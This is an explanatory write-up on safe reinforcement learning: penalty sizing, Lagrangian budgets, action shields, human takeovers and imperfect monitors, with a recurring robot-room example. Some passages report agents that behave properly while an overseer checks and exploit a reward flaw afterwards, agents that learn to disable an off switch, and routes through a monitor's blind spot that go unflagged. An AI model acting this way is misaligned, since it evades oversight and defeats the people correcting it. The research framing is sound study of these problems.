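| 0.2 | no | 9.6 mm | 1 of 30 |
| 5 | no | 9.9 mm | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | no | 17.3 mm | 2 of 10 |
| 0.2 | yes | 47.9 mm | 30 of 30 |

Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 had almost no effect on the distance the arm kept from the pillars, and multiplying it by 50 had an inconsistent effect. The simulated pillars drift by up to 15 mm, which the arm cannot detect. A large penalty therefore gives the policy an incentive to keep the arm about 15 mm away, but not to leave room for pillars thicker than those in training. This may explain the average distance of 17.3 mm, although results varied widely between runs.

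The proximity penalty also eliminated collisions at least eight times sooner. The median run was collision-free from 15,000 training steps onward, compared with 127,500 without the penalty. The penalty didn't make the arm learn the task faster. By the end of training, arms with the penalty reached the goal in 93.5% of test episodes, compared with 99.0% for arms without it. The missed goals were mostly at the far edge of the target area. A proximity penalty can also be too large. Doubling its weight stopped three of ten runs from learning to reach the goal at all.

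The arms settled well inside the 80 mm zone because the penalty starts at zero at the zone's edge and grows with the square of the intrusion. Suppose an agent gains x points by going a distance x over a limit and loses wx². Its best choice is to go over by 1/(2w), which is above zero for any finite weight w. If it loses wx instead, any weight above 1 keeps it within the limit. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties such as squares usually enforce a limit exactly only as their weight approaches infinity, while some penalties with a kink at the limit can do so at a finite weight. A designer who uses a monitor's graded score as a squared penalty should therefore start the penalty some distance before the real limit, as Hao did.

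In this study, the arm couldn't observe the pillars' thickness, so it followed the same path whatever their size, and each extra millimetre of radius reduced the margin by a millimetre. A conventional planner that could see the pillars stayed about 49 mm away at every thickness and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long.

An agent can also learn to keep a margin without a proximity penalty, as Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues found in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025). They studied algorithms such as SAC, which give the agent a bonus for varying its actions, weighted by a temperature α. Fewer actions are safe near a hazard, so the agent earns less of this bonus there and tends to stay where more actions are safe. A simulated pendulum rewarded for leaning towards 40 degrees stood closer to upright when trained at a higher temperature, and it withstood stronger disturbances.

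The entropy bonus weakens the guarantee from the threshold theorem. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected return including the bonus and α is the temperature. That probability is never zero, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe. For an unsafe action to be a thousand times less likely than a safe one, its Q must be 6.9α lower, so a higher temperature requires a larger penalty. Developers often deploy an agent with a policy that always takes the most likely action, and Massiani and colleagues prove that this policy is safe when the penalty is above a finite threshold.

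Too high a temperature can make the robot over-cautious again. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling over, higher temperatures produced a slower but steadier gait in some runs. In other runs, the robot learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

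## Can the size of the penalty be learned during training?

Yes. The designer can set a budget of violations, and the training program then raises the penalty while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under. This is the usual approach, but the agent tends to alternate between going over budget and staying under it, and several papers from 2026 try to stop that. Alternatively, the agent can calculate a large enough penalty from its own estimates of future reward, as in ROSARL. This method sharply reduced collisions in a simulated robot task where a collision ends the episode, although part of the theorem behind it is false.

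### A budget of violations

The aim of constrained reinforcement learning is to

maximise J(π) subject to N(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected task return of the policy π, N(π) is its expected number of violations (discounted the same way as rewards), and d is the budget. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process.

Suppose the robot in the room has a budget of 0.45. The shortcut breaks the rule once, on the second step, so it uses 0.9, and the detour uses nothing. The best the robot can do within the budget is to take the shortcut on half of its trips. This uses 0.45 on average and gives an average return of 7.33, halfway between the shortcut's 8.1 and the detour's 6.561. The best policy under a budget may therefore have to choose at random, whereas without a budget there is always an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time it is in the same state.

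The standard method combines the two quantities in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[N(π) − d]

The number λ is the multiplier, and it can't be negative. For a fixed λ, the part λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is also the optimal policy under an ordinary violation penalty of λ. The multiplier is therefore a penalty that the training program can adjust. After each round of training, the program sets

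new λ = λ + η[N(π) − d]

or zero if the result is negative, where η is a step size. With η = 1, and a robot that always finds the best route for the current multiplier, training goes like this.

| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Violations (discounted) | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | Shortcut | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Shortcut | 0.9 | +0.45 |
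| 4 | 1.35 | Shortcut | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 1.80 | Detour | 0 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 1.35 | Shortcut | 0.9 | +0.45 |

From round 4 onwards the robot alternates between the two routes. Averaged over many rounds, it meets the budget exactly and earns 7.33. But whenever the designer stops training, the robot either uses twice its budget on every trip or takes the detour on every trip.

Smaller steps only keep the multiplier closer to 1.71, where the two routes tie. As in the slippery room in the previous section, no fixed penalty makes a mixture of the two routes the only optimal policy.

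Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Tossing a coin at every decision solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do this.

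Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training, while the agent works. The agent treats the multiplier as part of the state, so it learns a good policy for every value of the multiplier. They prove that the agent's behaviour then meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. In the room, the deployed robot would alternate between the routes and need the monitor for as long as it operated, because the updates depend on the monitor's reports.

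### Why the swings get larger

The robot in the table changes its route as soon as the multiplier crosses 1.71. A real agent learns gradually, so its policy lags behind the multiplier. If the robot keeps its old route for three more rounds after each crossing, the multiplier climbs to 3.15 before the robot switches to the detour and drops to 0 before the robot switches back. The robot gets wet for seven rounds in a row and stays dry for the next seven.

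Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of how far violations have exceeded the budget, which makes it an integral controller, a type that reacts late and overshoots. An earlier fix, the PID controller, also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues also estimate other influences on the violations, such as changes in the policy, and cancel them out. They start the budget at the agent's current level of violations and tighten it smoothly.

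These are the shares of training in which agents exceeded their budget on one of their tasks, where they steer a simulated race car to a goal. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and TD3 refines DDPG.

| Learning algorithm | Standard multiplier | PID | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

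The new method did best with every algorithm, though only by a small margin with DDPG and TD3. It also helped all four algorithms on a second task, where a car pushes a box. Agents still exceeded the budget in at least 29% of training on both tasks, so these methods are a poor fit when violations during training do real harm.

The exact percentages are somewhat unreliable because they vary a lot between runs. The figure for TRPO with a standard multiplier is 64% in this comparison and 87% in another in the same paper. Changing one setting of Zhang and colleagues' method from 0.01 to 1 also raised the PPO agents' share from 20% to 70%, although they present the method as a way to avoid hand-tuning. Even at 70%, it did better than the older methods, which had shares of 79% and 84% in that test.

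Controlling the multiplier better doesn't remove the tie. A robot that always took the best route for the current multiplier would still have to switch back and forth between routes.

### Making the mixture the best policy

A common way around the tie is to store the policy from every round of training and pick one at random to deploy, which meets the budget on average. This takes a lot of memory, and the chosen policy may far exceed the budget. In the room example, a designer who picked once and kept the result would have an even chance of deploying a robot that gets wet on every trip.

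Two papers by the same group change the problem so that a single policy comes out best. In Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the training program also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the overspending. The effective penalty for one more violation is then

λ + β × (violations − budget)

or zero if that is negative, where β sets the strength of the squared term. The penalty now depends on how often the current policy breaks the rule. If the robot takes the shortcut too often, the penalty rises and the detour becomes better. If it takes the shortcut too rarely, the penalty falls. A mixture can therefore be the single best choice.

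With β = 10 and a multiplier that starts at 0, the best policy in the room takes the shortcut on 69% of trips. Under the paper's update rule, the excess over 50% halves each round, so the share falls to 59.5%, then to about 55%, and approaches 50% without overshooting. Lu and colleagues saw the same smooth convergence in a small cliff world where a standard method kept oscillating. Their method offers a guarantee for the final policy, but there's little evidence yet that it improves performance, since it did about as well as established methods on larger robot-control tasks.

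*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the group's other paper, uses the same bonus for varied actions as SAC. The bonus breaks ties by making one mixture better than all the others. If the robot chooses its route at the start and the bonus has a temperature of 0.1, it takes the shortcut on 73% of trips at a multiplier of 1.6, on 50% at 1.71 and on 10% at 1.95. Each multiplier now has one best policy, which changes smoothly with the multiplier, so the updates can settle. The drawback is that the robot's other choices also become slightly random.

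This paper also drops an assumption behind most earlier guarantees for the final policy, that an episode might begin in any state. For the robot, that would include starting on the wet floor. The paper improves the bound on training time too. Halving the allowed error multiplies the number of policy updates by 64 under the earlier paper's bound and, ignoring logarithmic factors, by about 11 under the new one. These are worst-case bounds for simple kinds of policy, not measured training speeds.

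A designer might also want a different penalty in each place, instead of one multiplier for the whole task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two problems with using a neural network to set these penalties. The network may spread a penalty from a hazard to safe places nearby. And once the agent stops visiting a hazard, further training may erase the penalty there, even though the hazard is just as dangerous. The paper stabilises training by adding a squared penalty here too.

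### A budget of zero

If no violations are acceptable, the designer can set the budget to zero. The multiplier can then never fall, because no agent has fewer than zero violations. In the deterministic room, it rises from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.8, where the robot takes the detour. The multiplier then stays at 1.8 rather than oscillating, so the method has found a sufficient penalty without a formula.

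On the slippery detour from the previous section, where the robot slips on 1% of trips, the multiplier keeps rising by 0.01 per round. After about 65,000 more rounds it passes 656, and standing still becomes the best policy. This meets the designer's requirement, since standing still is the only way to have no violations. A designer who wants the robot to keep working has to choose a budget that some useful policy can meet.

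### ROSARL's estimate

In ROSARL, Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid setting a budget and look for a penalty that makes the safest policy optimal. The previous section gave their formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state:

(R_min − R_max) · D/K

The diameter D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. Each pair of policies has a state from which their chances of ending safely differ most. The controllability K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

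The definition of the controllability K needs correcting. Two different routes that are both perfectly safe have a difference of zero, so K is zero in a room with two dry routes, and the formula divides by K. Nangue Tasse and colleagues write that K is 1 in every deterministic task, so they presumably mean to exclude pairs of equally safe policies.

Part (i) of their theorem states that every optimal policy is as safe as possible for any reward below the formula's value. Part (ii), questioned in the previous section, states that any reward above that value makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. If both parts were true, the formula would give the exact threshold.

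Part (ii) fails on a very small task in which a robot stands between a goal and some lava, each one step away. Task rewards lie between −1 and 0, and reaching the goal earns 0. Both D and K are 1, so the formula gives −1. If the reward for entering the lava is −0.5, part (ii) implies that the robot should enter it. But the goal is worth more, so the optimal policy is safe. The proof has a sign error. It replaces a quantity that is zero or negative with a positive one.

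In the paper's example, the goal is two steps away, the unsafe state is one step away, and every step has a reward of −1. With no randomness, the formula gives the true threshold, −2. If each move goes wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives −2.5, but comparing the two policies directly gives about −2.11.

Later versions of the work make weaker claims. In a 2024 workshop poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe for all task rewards, and use the diameter and controllability only to bound it from above and below. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The abstract of the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), describes the method as a simple algorithm that works well in experiments and doesn't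 mention an exact bound.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm never measures D or K. Many learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there. ROSARL records the lowest and highest values estimated so far, and whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with

lowest value − highest value

or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. All the records start at zero. The idea is that the gap between the best and worst returns is about (R_max − R_min) · D, and that K is 1 if the environment is deterministic.

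In the room, the penalty would be zero until the robot first reached the goal, then jump to 10, because the goal is worth 10 and no state has a value below zero. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the wet floor doesn't end the episode and the room has discounting. But 10 happens to be a good choice, since it is well above the 1.71 that the robot needs and well below the 656 at which a slippery detour makes the robot stand still. Like the phased-in penalties for legged robots, starting from zero lets the agent find the task reward before violations are heavily penalized.

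The penalty affects the value estimates used to compute it. Suppose the state with the lowest value is one where the agent collides with probability q whatever it does, and otherwise earns nothing. A penalty of P gives this state a value of −qP, so the next penalty is the highest value plus qP. If the highest value is 10, the penalty settles at 10/(1 − q), which is about 13 for q = 0.25 and 100 for q = 0.9. This partly makes up for leaving out K, because the penalty grows when the agent has less control. But if the agent reaches a state where a collision is certain, the penalty grows without limit. Unlike a multiplier, the penalty never decreases, because the gap between the highest and lowest recorded values never shrinks.

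### Penalty size and training time

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off on the lava grid from the previous section, where the agent starts next to the lava. Reaching the goal added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.1. They trained agents with fixed penalties from 0 to 5, averaging over 70 runs. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones to long training, and the learned penalty gave a good balance between the two. The chart normalises training times, so it doesn't show how many extra steps the safer policies required.

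The learned penalties ranged from about 1.25 to 2.75. They were larger when more of the agent's actions were random, as expected from the feedback described above. Agents also fell into the lava more often in those conditions, which was unavoidable because they started beside it.

The main comparison used Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks. A robot moves to a series of goals among obstacles, and in this comparison the first collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The methods tested were ordinary TRPO, TRPO with ROSARL's penalty, TRPO with a multiplier, and CPO, which is designed to keep every policy update within the budget. The budget was zero. Over ten seeds, the agents with ROSARL's penalty crashed far less than the others and still reached goals, but their returns were lower. The other three methods earned high returns but often crashed.

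It's surprising that the multiplier did so badly here, since with a budget of zero it should keep rising until the robot stops crashing. Its steps may have been too small for it to rise enough before training ended. The researchers took the multiplier method from a benchmark that uses a budget of 25 per episode, but in their version an episode contains at most one collision. They also tried a budget of 25, which their agent could therefore never exceed. The comparison shows that ROSARL's penalty beat this implementation, but it doesn't show how the penalty would do against a multiplier tuned for the task.

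ROSARL did less well in the original version of the task, where the robot can hit an obstacle and carry on. The agents with its penalty again had fewer violations than the others, but they struggled to earn reward. The penalty applied on every step in an unsafe area, so the total penalty for one mistake could be many times the estimated amount. This is a serious limit because, in earlier experiments, penalties compared best with blocking when a violation didn't end the attempt.

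### Optimal under which penalty?

Changing the penalty changes the shaped reward, which may change the optimal policy. Changing a potential doesn't have this effect, because the same policies are optimal under every potential. When the multiplier in the room example rises from 1.35 to 1.80, the best route changes from the shortcut to the detour, so a robot that had already learned the best route has to learn a new one.

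With a budget, training still has a fixed target, the solution to the constrained problem, and the multiplier is only a means of finding it. That solution is the best safe policy only if the budget is zero. ROSARL also has a fixed target, the safest policy, but the agent may be learning an unsafe policy while its estimate of the penalty is still too low.

Learning curves are harder to read when the penalty changes. If a robot takes the shortcut on every trip, its shaped return is 6.89 at a multiplier of 1.35 and 6.48 at 1.80, even though its behaviour is the same. Plotting task return and violations separately avoids this problem. A convergence test based on a moving average could also wrongly count the alternating robot as converged, because its average reward is steady over any even number of rounds even though it changes its route every round.

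*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of violations for the agent to learn from. The agent's estimate of which states are safe then gets worse, and this can make the policy unsafe again.

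## What does an agent learn when the monitor overrides its actions?

When a monitor replaces an unsafe action, the agent proposes one action and carries out another. The training program must credit the reward that follows to one of the two. An intervention penalty discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions, but it can also make the agent avoid places where the monitor is likely to step in, even when the best route goes through them. Some learning algorithms ignore overrides completely, and others learn to get around the monitor.

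### Credit for a step that never happened

Suppose the robot in the room stands at A and proposes stepping onto the wet floor. The monitor replaces this with a sidestep onto a dry path around the patch, and the robot reaches the goal three steps later. From A, this path is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, while the shortcut would have been worth 9. The training program determines what the robot learns about the two steps.

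| What the program does | Learned value of proposing the wet step | Learned value of the dry step |
|---|---|---|
| Masks the wet step | none, because the robot can't propose it | 7.29 |
| Replaces it and gives the proposal the substitute's result | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Does the same, but subtracts an intervention penalty of 0.5 | 6.79 | 7.29 |
| Replaces it and credits only the executed step | its starting value | 7.29 |

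In the second row, the two steps tie, so the robot may propose the wet step on every trip, and more training won't change that. If the designer then removes the monitor, the robot walks through the water. Any intervention penalty above zero breaks the tie.

In the last row, the monitor never lets the wet step happen, so the robot gets no data about it. The robot soon prefers the dry step if its estimates start at 0, but it proposes the wet step forever if they start at 10, because high starting estimates encourage exploration and no data ever lowers this one. If the program subtracts a penalty and records the reduced reward with the executed sidestep, the robot learns that the safe step is worth less than it is.

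Researchers disagree about which action to record. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the value estimates on the executed action, not only on the unsafe proposal. According to *RECREG*, the earlier method Recovery RL treats the proposal as if the agent had executed it, which makes the override part of the environment. The textbook's advice doesn't suit every algorithm, since Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents failed when the program recorded only the monitor's corrections.

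*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding the agent's actions does not harm performance while a perfect monitor stays on. Such a monitor blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state where safety can no longer be guaranteed. The agent needs no penalty and doesn't need to know about the monitor. If its return is within some margin of the best possible in the monitored environment, then the agent and monitor together are within the same margin of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the monitor doesn't change during training and that every episode starts in a state where the agent can still stay safe.

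Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with monitors that approximate the ideal monitor. Over five seeds, the final returns matched or exceeded those of ordinary SAC. They also cite earlier reports of agents that kept triggering the monitor, which made control switch back and forth between agent and monitor. An intervention penalty could reduce this switching even when nobody plans to remove the monitor.

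### Masking or replacing

Masking requires an agent that can accept a list of allowed actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that replacing unsafe actions works even on an agent already trained without a shield.

When the shield replaces unsafe actions, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. At A, the robot might submit "forward, left, right", and the shield executes the first safe one. The program can then update its estimates for both the rejected actions and the executed one, which gives up to four updates from one step. Each rejected action receives either a penalty or the executed action's reward.

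An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes can still converge under all these versions, because the agent still faces such a process. Masking removes some of the actions, and replacement gives an unsafe proposal the same effect as its substitute. In general, the agent has to observe the shield's state along with its own, as it had to observe the monitor's state for the rule about the light.

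When the shield replaces actions, it may choose substitutes at random, but the probabilities in a given situation must also stay constant over time. A shield that learns better substitutes during training would break this condition. A fixed penalty for interventions is compatible with it because the penalty is just another reward, but the agent then converges to the best policy under the penalised reward.

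These guarantees hold only in the long run. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path, while agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on a worse one.

### Proposals that all look the same

When actions are numbers, such as velocities, many monitors replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In the earlier safety-layer example, a ball near a wall had a maximum velocity of 0.5, so proposals of 0.6, 1 and 5 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

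Overriding an agent's actions can hurt its performance even while the monitor is on. Suppose the best velocity is 0.2 and the agent currently proposes 1. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating whether a slightly different action would earn more. If the monitor replaces both 0.9 and 1 with the same velocity, they earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that it should slow down.

The usual remedy is an intervention penalty equal to the squared distance between the proposal and its substitute, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, the three proposals lose 0.01, 0.25 and 20.25 points. Slowing down now increases the agent's reward until it reaches 0.5, and from there the task reward can guide it to 0.2.

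Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalty on four tasks, with seven training runs each. With A2C, it clearly improved results for balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved them for controlling a building's temperature and electricity costs. It slightly worsened results in a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. A2C chooses its actions partly at random, so an agent that aims for the edge of the safe range will often overshoot and be penalized, which may explain the worse results there. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each task, which favours the penalty. On the pendulum, a large weight could lower the return a lot.

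### Which algorithms ignore the overrides?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general model of overrides, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to the ordinary process:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π

The function can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the action it currently proposes, so the model also covers an overseer who blocks an action because of what the agent would do somewhere else.

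Three of the four algorithms keep a table of values and credit the executed action with its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. They differ in how they estimate that value. The fourth, evolution strategies, tries variants of the whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward.

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | What it learns in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | by the best action there, as if no override could happen | the best policy for an environment without overrides |
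| Virtual Sarsa | by the action its own policy proposes there | the same |
| Empirical Sarsa | by the action the agent executes there | a policy that allows for later overrides but not for one on the current step, if it settles at all |
| Evolution strategies | not at all | the best policy given the overrides, if the search succeeds |

The proofs for the first three require the agent to execute every action in every state again and again. A perfect monitor prevents this, so the results apply best to monitors that sometimes let an unsafe action through. If the monitor in the room missed one wet step in 20, Q-learning would eventually value the wet step at 9 and the dry step at 7.29. It would then propose the wet step every time, although the monitor would override 95% of those proposals.

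Langlois and Everitt built a small test to show the differences. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and ends up with the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Whenever the agent is about to do the real task, an overseer checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

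Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test, ignoring discounting.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | does the task properly | exploits | 2.7 |

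An agent that always chose the real task and did it properly would score 1.8 on average. Q-learning scores far lower because the overseer catches the agent almost every time and the agent never adjusts. Empirical Sarsa learns to go where nobody checks. Evolution strategies produce an agent that behaves well during the check and exploits the flaw in the reward afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because their failure makes the flaw obvious.

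Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable, though. In one further test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In another, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink whisky for a small reward, even though it made many of the agent's later moves random, while the other two avoided it.

A designer who wants Q-learning to take overrides into account can record the proposed action instead of the executed one. The override then becomes part of the environment's response. This works only if the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, so it does not work with the overseer who checks the simulation.

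### When an intervention penalty changes the best route

At A, the robot could propose the sidestep itself and avoid the penalty without giving up any reward. If an agent can always propose what the monitor would have done, it can behave in exactly the same way without being penalised, so an intervention penalty of any size leaves the best executed behaviour unchanged.

This doesn't hold when the agent can't prevent the overrides. Suppose the robot drifts towards the water at A on half of its trips, whatever action it proposes, and the monitor steers it back onto the dry path. Another dry route avoids A but takes seven steps.

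| Intervention penalty | Five steps, through A | Seven steps, avoiding A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | 5.31 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 5.31 |

When the penalty is above about 2.77, the robot earns the most reward by taking the longer route. While the monitor is on, the longer route has no safety benefit, because both routes are equally dry. If the designer plans to remove the monitor, the longer route is the right one, because an unmonitored robot would get wet on half of its trips through A.

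*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method for training agents that will later work without a monitor. A backup policy takes over when the agent proposes an action riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a set margin. For learning, the episode ends there with a reward of −1. Losing the rest of the episode is itself a large penalty. In the example with the drift, half of the trips through A would never reach the goal, so the longer route would be best even if the reward for an override were 0.

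They prove that if the agent always has some action the monitor allows, any penalty above zero makes every optimal policy avoid overrides entirely. This holds because their task rewards are never negative, so continuing with allowed actions is worth at least 0, which is better than the penalty for an override. With negative task rewards, an agent might trigger the monitor on purpose to end the episode, much as Hao's robot arm ended up colliding in every episode. If the agent can reach a state where the monitor rejects every action, even a very large penalty may not prevent overrides, because the rewards collected on the way there can outweigh it.

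The method can cost task return. Take any policy to compare with, and let P be the probability that the monitor would override it at some point, with later overrides counting less. If training gets within ε of the best return in the penalised problem, the agent's task return falls short of the other policy's by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the maximum return is 100. If the monitor would override a good policy with 1% probability, the agent loses at most 2 points plus ε. At 50%, the bound is 100 points, which is the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. The method therefore suits tasks that an agent can do well with few overrides.

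A larger penalty C allows a greater loss of return from overrides but puts a tighter limit on the extra risk of a violation due to imperfect training. In a more general version of the bound, C + 1/(1 − γ) replaces 2/(1 − γ), and the extra risk is at most ε/C. With γ = 0.99, raising C from 1 to 100 about doubles the possible loss and cuts the bound on the extra risk to a hundredth. In practice, the larger penalty might also make it harder to get as close to the best return.

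Some methods discourage overrides without changing the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that pulls each proposed action towards the monitor's substitute. Markgraf and colleagues point out that terms of this kind account for only the current step. Such terms therefore give the agent little reason to avoid situations where the monitor will have to override it later. In their tests with TD3, such a term did better in the navigation task than a penalty that also counted future overrides, but worse in the other three tasks, where safety and good performance mostly go together.

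### Penalties before a human takes over

A human overseer usually reacts a moment after the robot has gone wrong, so a penalty on the step where the takeover begins may miss the mistake. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, penalise the steps just before it. Their robot arm starts with a fixed policy that imitates 20 demonstrations and learns corrections to it. An operator can take control at any time. When that happens, the training program subtracts

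0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

from the reward i steps before the last autonomous step, for i = 0, 1 and 2. The three steps lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points. The penalty fades because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the takeover.

To limit the total penalty, the program penalises only the first two takeovers in an episode. The robot can lose at most 0.196 points this way, compared with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure. On the easiest task, inserting a peg into a hole, a successful attempt takes about 19 steps. Two extra steps would lower the discounted reward for success by about 0.34, so the penalty gives the robot little reason to take a longer path to avoid help. Because of the limit, the robot loses nothing from the third takeover onwards, and it can't observe how many have already happened.

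On the peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the reward shaping, the robot reached 92% and still needed frequent help when training stopped after 30 minutes. Iavorskaia and colleagues don't say whether those runs kept the penalty for failure, so some of the difference may come from its absence. Imitating the operator's corrections mattered more. Without it, the success rate was only 20%.

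Three steps last less than half a second on this robot, and the cause of a takeover may lie well before them. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, and people tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while.

Other methods place the penalty later. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives a negative reward at the start of a takeover and doesn't require near-optimal corrections from the operator. *ROVE* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot erasing a whiteboard succeeded 65% of the time when the penalty came after the operator had adjusted to the robot's position, and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. With the earlier penalty, the program treated the operator's first adjustments as part of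 a good recovery.

Teegavarapu and colleagues do the reverse and give a bonus for the steps that the human controls. In a standard algorithm, the value of a step includes the estimated value of the next state, so the bonus would spread back to earlier steps and reinforce the actions that triggered the takeover. They prevent this by keeping two sets of value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, and the other leaves it out and supplies the value of the next state.

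## What happens when the monitor makes mistakes?

A penalty discourages only what the monitor flags. If the monitor's mistakes are random, they effectively reduce the penalty, and a larger penalty can often make up for them. If the monitor always misses the same kind of violation, no penalty, however large, discourages that kind, and training can make it more common. In tests on a small language model, whether the mistakes followed a pattern seemed to matter more than how many there were.

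### Random mistakes

A false alarm is a flag on behaviour that obeyed the rule, and a missed violation is a violation without a flag. Let h be the share of violations that the monitor flags and f the share of compliant steps that it flags. With a penalty of c, a violation costs hc on average and a compliant step costs fc. On average, random mistakes therefore have the same effect as a perfect monitor with a penalty of

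(h − f)c

plus a charge of fc on every step.

Suppose the monitor in the room misses 20% of the robot's steps onto the wet floor and flags 5% of its other steps. With a perfect monitor, the detour became the best route at a penalty of 1.71, but with this one the penalty has to exceed 2.54. Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, h − f, which is only 0.75. The rest comes from false alarms on the detour's two extra steps.

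The difference h − f, which statisticians call Youden's index, also appears in research on programs that grade language models' answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that in group-relative training, where a model learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, grading errors multiply the learning signal by this index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where the grade is the only reward. If the index is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and grading errors only slow this down. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. They found the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors.

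A grader that sometimes rejects right answers can slow learning a lot. In one model, once most answers are right, training four times as long cuts the share of wrong answers to a sixteenth of its earlier value if the grader never rejects a right answer, but only to a quarter if it sometimes does.

A safety penalty deters an agent from breaking a rule only if (h − f)c exceeds the task reward gained by breaking it, where h is the monitor's hit rate, f is its false-alarm rate, and c is the size of the penalty. A positive index (h − f) is therefore not enough if the penalty is too small relative to that gain.

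### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A real monitor tends to make the same mistake in the same situation. This undermines the earlier result that the best policy for the task stays optimal under a penalty of any size if it never triggers the monitor. With false alarms, a policy can obey the rule and still be penalized. Another policy then scores higher if the penalties it avoids exceed the task return it gives up.

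Suppose a wall closes off the shortcut, so that the dry five-step detour is the best route for the task. On 20% of trips, the monitor mistakes a shiny tile on the detour's second step for water. Another dry route avoids the tile but takes seven steps. With a penalty of c, the detour is worth 6.561 − 0.18c and the longer route 5.314, so the longer route is better when c is above about 6.9. Switching to it makes the robot slower and no safer. With larger penalties, even rare false alarms can change the best route. At 6,800, the penalty that the formula based on the number of states gave for this room, one false alarm in 1,000 trips would be enough.

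Suppose the shortcut is open again, but the monitor never detects water in one shaded corner of the wet patch. A three-step route through that corner is worth 8.1 whatever the penalty. If the penalty is 5, the robot does best by walking through the corner, and the monitor reports no violations.

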